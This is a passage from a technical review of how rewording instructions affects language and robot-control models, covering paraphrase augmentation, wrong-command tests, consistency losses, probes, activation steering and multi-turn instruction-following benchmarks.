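A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written command and produces movements for a robot. OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter language model that researchers fine-tuned to output actions as tokens. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks, developers usually train a version of it on a suite of ten tasks, each with one fixed command, then test it with the same ten commands. The wording varies even less than with one template per dataset in T0's training, because a template has blanks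 that change between examples.

Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA for another 2,000 steps on demonstrations it had already learned from, keeping the correct actions but replacing each command with one of 21 paraphrases. They trained a control model on the same demonstrations for the same number of steps, using only the original commands. They did this for two suites of tasks. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten goals, such as turning on the stove or putting a bowl on it, are set in the same scene. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot has to pick up one of two black bowls, and the command identifies the right one by its position.

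Each cell in the table gives the percentage of 250 attempts that succeeded. For this model, Li and colleagues tested held-out paraphrases only on Spatial.

| Suite and model | Original commands | Paraphrases also used in training | Held-out paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, before further training | 76.0 | 39.2 | – |
| Goal, control | 78.0 | 34.4 | – |
| Goal, with paraphrases | 78.4 | 74.4 | – |
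| Spatial, before further training | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| Spatial, control | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| Spatial, with paraphrases | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |

On Goal, rewording the command originally lowered the score by 36.8 points. Augmentation reduced the drop to 4.0 points, while the control model still lost 43.6, so the extra training steps cannot explain the improvement. However, the augmented model was trained on those same paraphrases, and the Goal result therefore does not show how it would handle new ones.

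The Spatial result is better evidence of generalization. The original model scored 28.0 points lower on held-out paraphrases than on the original commands, and the control scored 26.4 points lower, but the augmented model did about as well on both. A second training run gave nearly the same result.

The held-out paraphrases were fairly similar to the training ones. The same language model wrote both sets, but it was prompted to use a more conversational style for the held-out set. For one task, a held-out command and a training paraphrase both begin with "the plate is where". Li and colleagues acknowledge that commands written by people would be a stronger test.

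Before augmentation, synonyms lowered the score on Spatial by 14.8 points, typing errors by 28.8 and restructured sentences by 48.0. After augmentation, synonyms no longer lowered the score, and restructured sentences lowered it by only 2.4 points. Typing errors, which the training data did not include, still lowered it by 6.8.

### Attempts to avoid retraining

Before turning to training, Li and colleagues tried to fix the problem while the robot was running. At every step, the model read several versions of the command and produced an action for each, and the program carried out the action closest to all the others. With three paraphrases, this raised success on Spatial only from 47.6% to 53.2%, far below the 85.6% with the original command, although similar voting often improves language models' answers.

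The reason is easiest to see with a simple average. Suppose that each version of the command produces the right action plus a systematic error, caused by its wording, and a random error. If the random errors are independent and equally large, averaging K versions gives:

expected squared error = (average systematic error)² + random variance ÷ K

Using more paraphrases of an instruction reduces the random part of the error. It reduces the systematic part only if the errors caused by different wordings cancel out. For OpenVLA, they mostly did not cancel out, because every paraphrase was a worse prompt than the one command the model had learned.

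Another option is to replace the user's command with the most similar command from the training data, much as Jie and colleagues' extractor replaced each length request with a standard phrase. A program that compared three-letter sequences chose the right training command for 95.5% of all paraphrases, but only 75.7% of the restructured commands on Spatial. A wrong choice makes the robot do a different task. This approach also needs a list of everything users might ask for.

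### The wrong-instruction test

Adding paraphrases could make a model too robust, as Webson and Pavlick said of T0, because a model can give the same answer to many wordings by ignoring the command. Li and colleagues tested for this by giving a robot the command for a different task while keeping the scene and the definition of success the same. If the robot still completes the original task, it did not need the command.

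They express the result as a share:

share that depends on the command = (success with right command − success with wrong command) ÷ success with right command

OpenVLA succeeded on Spatial 85.6% of the time with the right command and 2.4% with the wrong one, a relative drop of 97%. The table shows very different results for OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger version that also receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist.

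| Suite | Right command | Wrong command | Share that depends on the command | Change with a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.0 | 96.4 | 2% | −1.6 |
| Long | 95.0 | 87.0 | 8% | −3.0 |
| Spatial | 96.8 | 74.4 | 23% | −1.0 |
| Goal | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100% | −10.4 |

On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT fetched the task's target item 96.4% of the time even when the command named a different one. The model could evidently identify the task from the arrangement of the scene, so its drop of only 1.6 points on paraphrased commands isn't evidence of skill with language. On the Goal suite, where only the command identifies the task, paraphrasing lowered its score by 10.4 points.

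When given the wrong command, the augmented OpenVLA completed the original task 2.8% of the time on Spatial and never on Goal, so its robustness did not come from ignoring commands.

A model could pass this test and still ignore small changes that matter, because a command for an entirely different task is easy to tell apart from the original. Some evidence on this comes from the paraphrases that the human reader judged to have changed the task. When given these instead of the original command, the control model completed the original task 40.2 points less often, and the augmented model only 1.9 points less often. Either the augmented model had learned to overlook real differences or the reader's standard was too strict. Li and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data.

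A test for written answers could make a small change to the request that should measurably change the answer. If the limit for a summary changes from at most 100 words to at most 50, the summary should get shorter. If it changes to at least 100 words, the model should no longer write a 60-word summary. A model that handles many paraphrases of one limit but fails these tests has learned to expect that limit.

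### Paraphrases from another source

In *CoTinyVLA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model with 0.9 billion parameters on paraphrased commands and tested it on rewordings from a separate benchmark. They made 20 paraphrases for each of 40 commands, and during training they replaced the original command with a paraphrase 80% of the time. The benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, changes the LIBERO tasks in seven ways, including reworded commands, different lighting and moved cameras.

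Without the paraphrases, success on reworded commands in the Spatial suite fell from 86.9% to 74.6%. Results for the other six kinds of disturbance hardly changed, so the paraphrases improved the model's handling of language rather than its overall robustness. The comparison uses only one training run for each version, but the choice of test cases alone can't explain a drop this large.

Lee and colleagues did not check whether their paraphrases kept the meaning of the commands. Some replaced "black bowl" with "dark bowl", which is harmless unless the scene contains another dark bowl. Twenty versions per command were also too few for some tasks. On the Long suite, where tasks have several stages, the fully trained model succeeded with 68.9% of the reworded commands, while the best larger model reached 94.8%.

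Which words are changed may matter more than how many paraphrases are added. Li and colleagues prompted their generator to preserve every reference to an object, and the resulting paraphrases lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score on Goal by 10.4 points. LIBERO-Para, a benchmark that also rewords object names, lowers it by about 33 points on the same tasks. Training only on paraphrases that keep the object names does not directly expose a model to the changes that lower scores most.

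In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) argue that adding paraphrases is an inefficient way to fix a fault in the model's design. Most vision-language-action models, which control robots, process the command and the camera image together. Yin and Zhang instead had T5, an older language model whose parameters they froze, read the command separately. They then trained the system's action-selection component from scratch, using only the original commands.

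This raised the success rate of a robot model called VLA-Adapter on LIBERO-Para from 46.8% to 70.9% and left its success rate on the original commands at about 98%. That is a large gain for much less data, but the new system's success rate is still 27 points lower on reworded commands than on the original ones. T5's pretraining data probably also included many of the alternative wordings, so the system benefits from varied language even though the robot data contain none. Yin and Zhang did not train the same model on paraphrases for comparison, and a developer could use both methods.

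### Extra losses and changing prompts

Ordinary augmentation only trains the model to give the right answer to each wording. Several methods add a loss that compares how the model handles the different wordings. For example, Sun and colleagues' consistency penalty penalizes differences in the model's output probabilities.

*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024) uses paraphrases to train the model's internal representations. For each training example, the method creates a second one with a reworded instruction and the same input and answer. An added loss pulls the representations of the two examples together while keeping those of examples with different meanings apart. Without this separation, the model could minimize the loss by representing every request in the same way.

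Liu and colleagues added a consistency loss to RetiJev for its questions about clinical decisions. For each question, the program keeps a running average of the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers under earlier wordings of the case. The loss grows as the current probabilities move away from that average. Adding it raised accuracy from 79.7% to 80.3% on decisions and from 65.9% to 68.9% on diagnosis. The diagnosis test had only 164 questions, so a gain of 3 points is about five more correct answers. Neither test compared different wordings of the same cases, so the gains don't directly show that the loss made the model less sensitive to wording.

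Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They added a penalty when the robot's action probabilities differed between the original command and a paraphrase. The table shows the results on Spatial.

| Further training | Original commands | Paraphrases also used in training | Held-out paraphrases | Wrong commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases only | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 2.8 |
| Half originals, half paraphrases | 82.4 | 78.4 | – | – |
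| Originals and paraphrases with penalty | 84.4 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 4.8 |

With 250 attempts per cell, none of the differences between adding the penalty and using paraphrases alone is clear. The penalty also requires the model to process each example twice. Teaching the right action for every wording had apparently already made the outputs similar across wordings, leaving little difference for the penalty to reduce.

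In Sun and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the penalty produced most of the gain. The two results need not conflict, because Sun and colleagues started with models that had already learned from many instructions and adjusted only a soft prompt. A penalty may be more useful when training can change little of the model, but nobody has varied these conditions one at a time.

*PAFT* (prompt-agnostic fine-tuning, 2025) changes the prompts instead of the loss. During fine-tuning, the program picks a prompt at random for each example, so that the model cannot rely on any one prompt. This follows the same principle as paraphrasing a robot's commands, and it avoids having to train on every example in every wording. The paper lists random choice as a limitation, since much of the training may go to wordings that the model already handles well. It suggests choosing prompts with a high loss more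 often. That could speed up learning, but a prompt may also have a high loss because its meaning has changed, and the method would then concentrate on the worst examples in the set.

### What augmentation costs

Training on paraphrases does not by itself seem to harm performance on the original wording. In the RetiJev pilot, accuracy on standard notes was 99.6% without paraphrases and 99.9% with them. OpenVLA's success rate on the original Spatial commands fell by 4.0 points after augmentation, but it also fell by 2.8 points in the control. In the second run, it fell by 2.4 points after augmentation and 5.6 points in the control. On Goal, both models improved slightly.

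After training with added paraphrases, the stronger OpenVLA-OFT's success with paraphrased commands rose from 89.6% to 96.8%, but its success with the original Goal commands fell by 3.2 points. A control trained further without paraphrases lost 2.8 points, which suggests that these losses come mainly from further training of a finished model. When Li and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high and 5,000 steps, OpenVLA lost 10 points on the original Spatial commands after training with paraphrases and 8.8 after training without them.

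This may also explain why Flan-T5 lost more than nine points when Sun and colleagues updated all its parameters on 1,000 paraphrased examples. They did not run a control on the same examples with the original instructions, so the paraphrases may not have caused the drop. A developer who sees such a loss could try a lower learning rate or fewer steps before giving up on augmentation.

Adding paraphrases can take little computing time or money. Li and colleagues' further training took about an hour, and generating and checking their paraphrases cost $7.25 for roughly 1,400 sentences, or about half a cent each. At that rate, five paraphrases for each of Alpaca's 52,000 instructions would cost somewhat more than $1,350, because the instructions are longer. Having people check these 260,000 paraphrases would cost far more, but the robot experiments suggest that automatic filters miss many changes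 in meaning.

A general chat model would probably gain much less than these specialised ones. OpenVLA had learned ten commands, and the first RetiJev model had learned notes from one generator. A chat model's training already includes many ways of asking for the same thing, and Dong and colleagues' results imply that a single rewording lowers GPT-5's IFEval score by at most 2.6 points. Wei and colleagues likewise found almost no benefit from extra templates once FLAN's training covered many datasets. The method helps most when a developer fine-tunes a model for one job with one fixed prompt, because rewording the prompt in that situation cut some robot models' successes by more than half.

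## What happens inside the model when wording changes

Training on paraphrases can stop a model from failing when someone rewords a request, but researchers can't tell from test scores why it failed. To find out, they examine the numbers the model computes before and while it writes an answer. They need access to those numbers, so most of these experiments use open models, often small ones.

### Hidden states and linear probes

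A hidden state is the list of numbers, often several thousand, that represents a token after a given layer of the model. Sun and colleagues measured distances between hidden states in Flan-T5. In most chat models, a token's hidden state can depend only on the text up to that token, so the last token of the prompt is the first whose state can reflect the whole request.

A linear probe is a formula for reading one fact from a hidden state. It multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the results and treats a high total as a "yes". Researchers fit the weights to examples with known answers. Suppose states had only two numbers and the weights were 2 and −1. A state of (3, 1) would score 5, and a state of (1, 4) would score −2. The weights also define a direction. Moving a state in the direction (2, −1) raises its score more than moving it the same distance in any other direction.

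Probes are often measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose a probe gives scores of 9, 7 and 4 to three requests that the model followed, and 6 and 2 to two that it didn't. Of the six pairs of a success and a failure, only the pair of 4 and 6 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

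### Predicting success before the answer begins

In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) combined 100 tasks with each of five constraint types from IFEval, such as requiring or forbidding certain keywords. Four models answered the prompts, and a program checked whether each answer met the constraint. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict whether it would, using the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

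On new tasks with familiar constraint types, the probe's AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.88, depending on the model. On constraint types left out of its training, it did little better than guessing.

The first result is weaker than it looks. Some types of constraint are much harder to follow than others, so a probe could do well just by detecting the type. Based on the paper's success rates for each type, a score that used only the type would have an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.91, slightly above the probe's for every model. This estimate assumes that the test mixed all five types, as its design suggests. Reliance on type would also explain why the probe failed on new types.

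Heo and colleagues also moved the hidden states along the probe's direction while the models were answering. This raised the share of answers that met the constraint by 2 to 6 points without reducing quality, and random changes to the states did worse. The gain is small, but it shows that the direction somewhat influences the answers, which a probe's score cannot show.

For IFEval++, Dong and colleagues trained a similar probe on 200 prompts that a model had followed and 200 that it had not. On another 1,200 prompts, they compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the prompt's text. The table shows each method's AUROC.

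| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| Prompt perplexity | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.757 | 0.759 |

The probe put about one pair in four in the wrong order. The true error rate is probably a little higher, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same 1,200 prompts. The probe may also have detected difficult constraint types, or requests that appeared in its training data in another version. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that internal states help estimate whether a model will comply but are inadequate in more complex cases.

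Prompts with more unexpected text (higher perplexity) did not fail more often, which suggests that unusual phrasing did not cause most failures. But perplexity covers the whole prompt, so an unusual topic may have hidden an effect of the phrasing.

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) appear to contradict these findings in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*. They trained probes on nine tasks, from word counts to sentiment, and found no sign of whether an answer would succeed or fail until it had begun. They conclude that models monitor constraints while writing rather than planning for them. But they supplied the answers themselves, and made incorrect examples by pairing prompts with correct answers to other prompts. For instance, a 20-word sentence served as a wrong answer to a request for five words. The hidden state at the end of a prompt could hardly predict which answer the researchers would attach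 to it, so this part of the experiment provides little evidence about planning.

In their more informative comparison between tasks, a probe trained on one task usually transferred poorly to others, and a single probe for all nine did not match the best specialised ones. Heo and colleagues' probe also failed on new types of instruction. Both results are evidence against one general signal for following constraints.

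### Phrasing or difficulty

Heo and colleagues then investigated what their direction represents by comparing changes in task familiarity, constraint difficulty and prompt phrasing. The direction was most closely related to phrasing, which suggests that rewording a request can make the model more likely to fail without making the request harder.

The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from 20 prompts with one type of constraint and two Llama 2 models. Rewording a prompt may also change more of the text than switching to an easier constraint does, which would tend to move the hidden state further even if the movement had no effect on the answer.

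*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) found that much of what a prompt does to hidden states survives paraphrasing. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers fitted a mathematical transformation from the states under one question to those under a paraphrase of a second question, which asked what emotion a text expressed. They then compared the result with the states under the second question's original wording. In most layers, the change was largely the same for the paraphrases and the original. The test used only three paraphrases, and its questions asked about a text rather than setting constraints on an answer. Wording could also still affect the answer, since a small difference in the hidden states could decide a close case.

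### Steering a model towards a constraint

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it, by adding a list of numbers called a steering vector to its hidden states while it runs. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), each constraint has its own steering vector.

To compute a vector for JSON, the researchers take requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" and pair each with a version that also requires valid JSON. They subtract the hidden state at the last token of the plain request from the hidden state at the last token of the version with the constraint. Averaging these differences over many requests removes most of what is specific to each topic and leaves the direction associated with JSON.

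They then calculate how much of this direction to add to a new request:

amount added = average position with the constraint − position of the new request

If requests for JSON average 12 along the direction and the new request is at 5, the program adds 7 in one layer, for every token. For length constraints, the researchers tried different amounts instead.

In tests on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, steering raised compliance from about 10% to about 30% when the prompt did not mention the format constraint. When the prompt did state the constraint, compliance was already between 60% and 90%, and steering clearly improved it in two of the four models.

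Steering worked well for lower-case text and highlighted passages. It worked less well for ending with a particular sentence, because the vector was an average over prompts that each required a different one. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering, also reports that exact strings and final sentences can be harder to produce than broad changes such as capitalisation.

Stolfo and colleagues computed a brevity vector from requests such as "The answer should be brief". As they added more of the vector, the answer to a request for a film plot shrank from 324 words to 81 and then to 23. Adding the vector also helped one model keep to limits of one to five sentences. But the vector only makes answers shorter, so it cannot set an exact length, such as 80 words.

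Each required word needed its own vector, which the researchers could compute from 20 examples. A vector computed from requests not to use a word made that word more likely. The researchers fixed this by computing a vector for including the word and subtracting it.

To measure how steering affected quality, the researchers had GPT-4o write five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer to each request should contain, then use them to grade the answers. Steering usually lowered the scores slightly when the prompt already stated the constraint. When the prompt did not state it, steering lowered them somewhat more, about as much as adding the constraint in words did. A few steered answers turned into nonsense or repetition. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) attributes such damage to applying a fixed amount of steering throughout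 the answer, and its method instead adjusts the strength at each step.

A steering vector has the same effect however the user words the request, but the system must first choose the right vector, much as Jie and colleagues' extractor had to find the right limit.

### Failing to register a constraint and failing to carry it out

Suppose a model stays within 100 words when asked for "at most 100 words" but writes 140 when asked for "no more than a hundred words". One explanation is that its hidden states did not represent the limit correctly. The other is that they did, but the model still exceeded the limit, perhaps because it lost track of the length. More varied wording in training should help with the first problem, while practice at counting, as in *LARFT*, is a better remedy for the second.

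Partly correct answers can suggest that a model registered a constraint it failed to meet. Zhan and colleagues' models typically missed an exact word count by only one word, which would be unlikely if they had not registered the number. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) makes the same argument from a requirement to use each word only once. Models averaged 78.6% for partial compliance but fully met the requirement only 28.4% of the time. However, many words in ordinary prose also occur only once, so the partial score is evidence that the models registered the requirement only if it is higher than the score for answers written without it.

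A better behavioural test is to keep the wording that failed and change the limit. If the model writes 140 words when the limit is 100 and 80 words when it is 50, the limit affects the length of its response to some extent.

Researchers can test more directly whether the model registered the limit by training a probe to read the limit itself rather than to predict success. They would train the probe on some wordings and apply it to the one that failed. But a probe may find information that the model never uses. For example, the word "hundred" in the prompt could leave a trace in the hidden state without affecting the length of the answer.

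Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers run the model on two wordings of an instruction, one that it follows and one that it doesn't, and copy a hidden state from one run into the other. If a state from the successful run corrects the failed one, something the model needed was missing or too weak at that point. If the patch has no effect, the problem may lie in a later step, or the researchers may have copied the wrong part.

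Steering results are harder to interpret in this way. When a steering vector improves compliance with a constraint that the prompt already states, the original signal may have been weak, or the vector may have compensated for a problem later in the model's computation.

### Recent evidence on the two explanations

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) shows that wording can affect a late step in the model's computation. Llama-3.2-3B had to count repeated items under five wordings of the same instruction, and the right answer was 10. Researchers converted the hidden state entering layer 26 into the number the model would have given if it had stopped there. With two of the wordings, this number was 10, but the model answered 10 with one and 14 with the other. With a third wording, the number at that layer was 8, yet the final answer was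 10. The intermediate result therefore does not reliably show whether the final answer will be correct.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) combined probes with patching in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* to study constraints that are implied rather than stated. For instance, a model asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash has to infer that the car must be there. The probes were 94.5% accurate in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% accurate in GPT-OSS-20B at detecting whether such a constraint applied.

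The researchers then copied in a hidden state from a version of the prompt that stated the constraint. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of the tempting wrong answer by about 600. In GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio hardly changed. They conclude that the constraint is present in the models but does not always affect the decision.

That is plausible for GPT-OSS-20B, although they patched only one token's state in one layer. For Qwen3-14B, the successful repair suggests the original state lacked something the explicit statement supplied. The high probe accuracy does not rule this out, because the prompts with and without the constraint differed in their text, and the probe may have picked up that difference.

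Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied an explicit ban on one word. Qwen2.5-7B had to complete 2,500 prompts, such as "The capital of France is", with one word other than the expected one. The model used the banned word in 5% of its answers when it would rarely have chosen that word anyway, and in 44% when the word's probability without the ban was at least 80%.

The words "Do not" and the forbidden word received about as much attention in failures as in successes. Attention is the mechanism that brings information from other tokens into a token's hidden state. Successes and failures differed in the last six of the model's 28 layers. Among prompts where the word was very likely without the ban, the ban lowered its average probability from 0.93 to 0.22 in successes, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 in failures. Part of this gap follows from Rana's definition of a failure as an answer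 that contained the word.

In 40% of the failures, the ban made the word less likely, but not by enough, which is consistent with the model registering the constraint but having a stronger tendency to use the word. In 33%, the ban had little effect, so the model may not have registered it at all. In the other 27%, the ban made the word more likely. The model may have registered the word without the "do not", much as Stolfo and colleagues' vectors for forbidden words promoted those words. Patching supports this. When Rana replaced the late hidden states in failures with states from the same prompts without the ban, the forbidden word became less likely, by up to 15 percentage points.

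This experiment used one wording of the ban and one model, so it explains failures in general better than failures after rewording. Hu, Wang and colleagues studied rewording itself in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), using multiple-choice questions and two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. They altered each question in six ways, including changing the sentence structure and adding irrelevant material. About 8% of the alterations changed Qwen's answer from right to wrong, and about 7% changed Gemma's.

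The hidden state often changed a lot without changing the answer. To predict failures, the researchers combined the size of this change, its growth over a few later layers, and the right option's lead before the wording changed. This gave an AUROC of 0.953 for Qwen and 0.910 for Gemma. For Qwen, the original lead alone gave 0.869. Many failures therefore occurred on questions where the model had already been close to choosing another option.

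Hu and colleagues also tried to repair Qwen's failures on a separate set of questions by moving the output of one component in layer 54 towards its value under the original wording. This corrected 13 of 27 failures, while random changes of the same size corrected none in 108 attempts. An earlier version of the test had shown no clear benefit, but the researchers settled on the revised method before running it on the new questions. The repair requires the hidden state from the original wording, so it is useful for diagnosis but not in a chatbot.

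When the researchers rearranged the answer options, 28 of 32 harmful rewordings caused a failure in only one of four orders, and none did so in all four. These failures look more like close decisions that a small change can reverse, since a model that had misunderstood the new wording should have failed more consistently. The same may be true of a constraint that depends on one choice, such as whether to open with a bracket for JSON. But a word limit depends on hundreds of tokens, so a model could start with the right limit in its hidden states and still exceed it.

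## Requests as real users make them

Most of the prompts in the experiments so far came from researchers, who wrote complete requests and often chose constraints because a program could check them. In real conversations, people ask for things that no program can check, leave out details, add them later or refer to an object by another name.

### Constraints from real conversations

In *WildIFEval*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied which constraints people set, using messages from Chatbot Arena, a public website for trying out models. They took the first message of each conversation and removed coding requests, toxic messages and anything not in English. They then used Llama 3.1 405B to estimate how likely each message was to contain constraints, kept the top 10%, and used GPT-4o to split these requests into separate constraints. After further filtering, 7,523 requests remained,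 with just over three constraints each on average.

One user wanted a poem about a puppy who is nervous about being adopted. The poem had to be 16 lines long, mention the puppy's black spots and give his new family at least two lines of speech. A program can count the lines. It can also search for "black spots", but it would reject a poem that describes the spots as "black as coal". Identifying which lines the family speaks takes judgement.

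Lior and colleagues sorted the constraints into eight types. The two most common were what to include or avoid and which topics to emphasise. The others were length, format, style and tone, the model's role, answer quality, and how to edit a text. They did not count how many constraints a program could check, but the common types mostly concern content, which is hard to check by matching words. IFEval leaves out most such constraints.

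The share also depends on how exact the check has to be. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a language model is prompted to write a checking program for a requirement only if the program can check it exactly. Under that rule, only the line count in the puppy poem would clearly qualify.

Lior and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge whether responses met each constraint. They tested 14 models and found that even the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, broke at least one constraint in 25% to 30% of requests. A model may favour its own answers when judging, but three other judges also ranked DeepSeek-V3 first on a sample of 500 requests.

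Models satisfied all of a request's constraints less often when it had more of them, but the share of individual constraints they satisfied did not depend on how many there were. As with the ten versions of each request in IFEval++, passing every check gets harder as the number of checks grows, even if each check is as easy as before. But the requests with six constraints were not made by adding four to the requests with two, so the result does not show that adding a constraint leaves the others as easy to satisfy.

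Length was the hardest type of constraint for most models, especially when users asked for an exact number of words. The judge may have wrongly marked some responses as failures, since Peng and colleagues found that a language model made many mistakes when checking lengths.

The models ranked in similar order on these real requests and on IFEval, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90. The match with MMLU was even closer, at 0.96, although MMLU tests knowledge. The models ranged from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, so all three rankings probably reflect general ability more than skill with constraints.

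### One request spread over several messages

WildIFEval contains only the first message of each conversation, but people often add details later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete requests into pieces to test how well models handle this.

One of their requests is a school mathematics problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. Laban and colleagues split it into five pieces:

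- How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?
- He's preparing for a snowball fight with his sister.
- He can make 20 snowballs per hour.
- He's trying to get to 60 total.
- The problem is that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

After four pieces, the answer seems to be three hours. The last piece changes it to five, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12 an hour.

GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It had the full list of pieces of the request and revealed at most one per turn, choosing the piece that best fitted the conversation and rewording it lightly. If the tested model asked a question, the simulated user could reply with the relevant piece. The conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the pieces ran out, and was scored by the model's best answer. A model could therefore make several attempts, but had only one when it received the complete request.

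Splitting a request changes its wording as well as its timing. To test the effect of the wording alone, Laban and colleagues also gave models all the pieces at once, as a list in a single message. The table shows GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

| Task | Original request | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
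| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across 15 models and all six tasks, scores with the list averaged 95.1% of those with the original request. With one piece per turn, they fell by 39%, so spreading the request over several turns lowered scores far more than rewording it did. Rewording mattered more for the weakest models, which scored between 86% and 92% of their original scores with the list. This is consistent with Dong and colleagues' results, which allow for larger paraphrase gaps in small models.

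Laban and colleagues took 31 of the more complicated requests and split each into anything from two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both became much less reliable when a request was split in two, and further splitting made comparatively little difference. This partly answers the objection that no real user would reveal a request in such small fragments.

### Lower scores and less predictable ones

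The researchers ran every request ten times in each form. They defined a model's aptitude, or best-case performance, as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. On average, splitting the request lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%.

When requests were split into pieces, the average best-case score fell from about 76 to 65 points, and the 10th percentile fell from about 53 to 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the narrowest range of scores on complete requests, from 70 to 83, but its scores on split requests ranged from 20 to 71. Stronger models were more consistent than weaker ones on complete requests, but this advantage largely disappeared when requests were split.

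These percentages make the two effects look more separate than they are. In four of the six tasks, an answer is either right or wrong, so a model that goes from solving a problem in all ten runs to solving it in six keeps an aptitude of 100 on that problem, while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The models could therefore usually still solve the tasks, but no longer did so reliably.

Some of the variation comes from the simulated user, which could reveal the pieces of the request in a different order each time. When both the user and the model always chose the most probable token, the gap between good and bad runs was still around 30 points. The same setting made models much more consistent when they had the complete request.

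Laban and colleagues identified several causes from the conversations. Models offered complete solutions too early, filling in missing details with assumptions, and then relied too much on those solutions when new information arrived. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. Long answers made the problem worse because they tended to contain more assumptions. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote longer answers than the others and did no better.

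A further experiment supports the view that a model's earlier answers interfere with its later ones. After the last piece, the simulated user told the model that its solutions had been wrong, repeated all the pieces and asked it to try again. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces at once | 84.4 | 90.9 |
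| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier ones repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the final reminder than with the single-message list alone, even though the reminder contained everything in the list. Because the reminder repeated the user's earlier messages, forgetting them cannot explain the gap. The remaining difference was the rest of the conversation, including the model's own wrong answers. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start a new conversation with all their requirements in one message.

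The simulated conversations are simpler than real ones because the user never changes their mind and always supplies every detail in the end. For this reason, and because a model gets credit for its best attempt, the researchers think they have probably underestimated the problem. But a real user might notice a wrong assumption and correct it, which would help. The tasks all had answers that could be scored, so the experiment does not show whether the same thing happens when a model writes a poem.

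### Results for newer models

The problem was smaller in later models but had not disappeared. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the six tasks with newer models and found a drop of 33% instead of 39%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The article compares split requests with the single-message list, and by that measure the original drop would have been about 36%, so the improvement may be only half as large as it looks.

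Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports falls of at least 31% for every model it tested when mathematics problems were split across a conversation. Training models on such conversations recovered between 75% and 100% of the loss, so the gap comes at least partly from what models have practised. The trained models then needed little extra training to improve on other kinds of task, but the smallest model did worse on complete requests.

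In *TurnWise* (2026), GPT-5 Chat also did worse over several turns than in its own single-turn answers. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models on questions split over several turns, with a search system supplying documents. Each model became less consistent, by 5.1 to 7.8 points, while its best runs stayed nearly as good. Without documents, good and bad runs declined by similar amounts. Splitting a question over several turns therefore often makes models less consistent, but performance can also fall without much change in consistency.

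Models can also stop following a clearly stated constraint as a conversation gets longer. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) took constraints from real conversations and tested whether models kept to them over many simulated turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% as the conversation went on when there was a single constraint, and by more than 40% when there were several at once. A user who asks for short answers at the start may have to repeat the request later, even if the model followed it at first.

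### Instructions that go against habit

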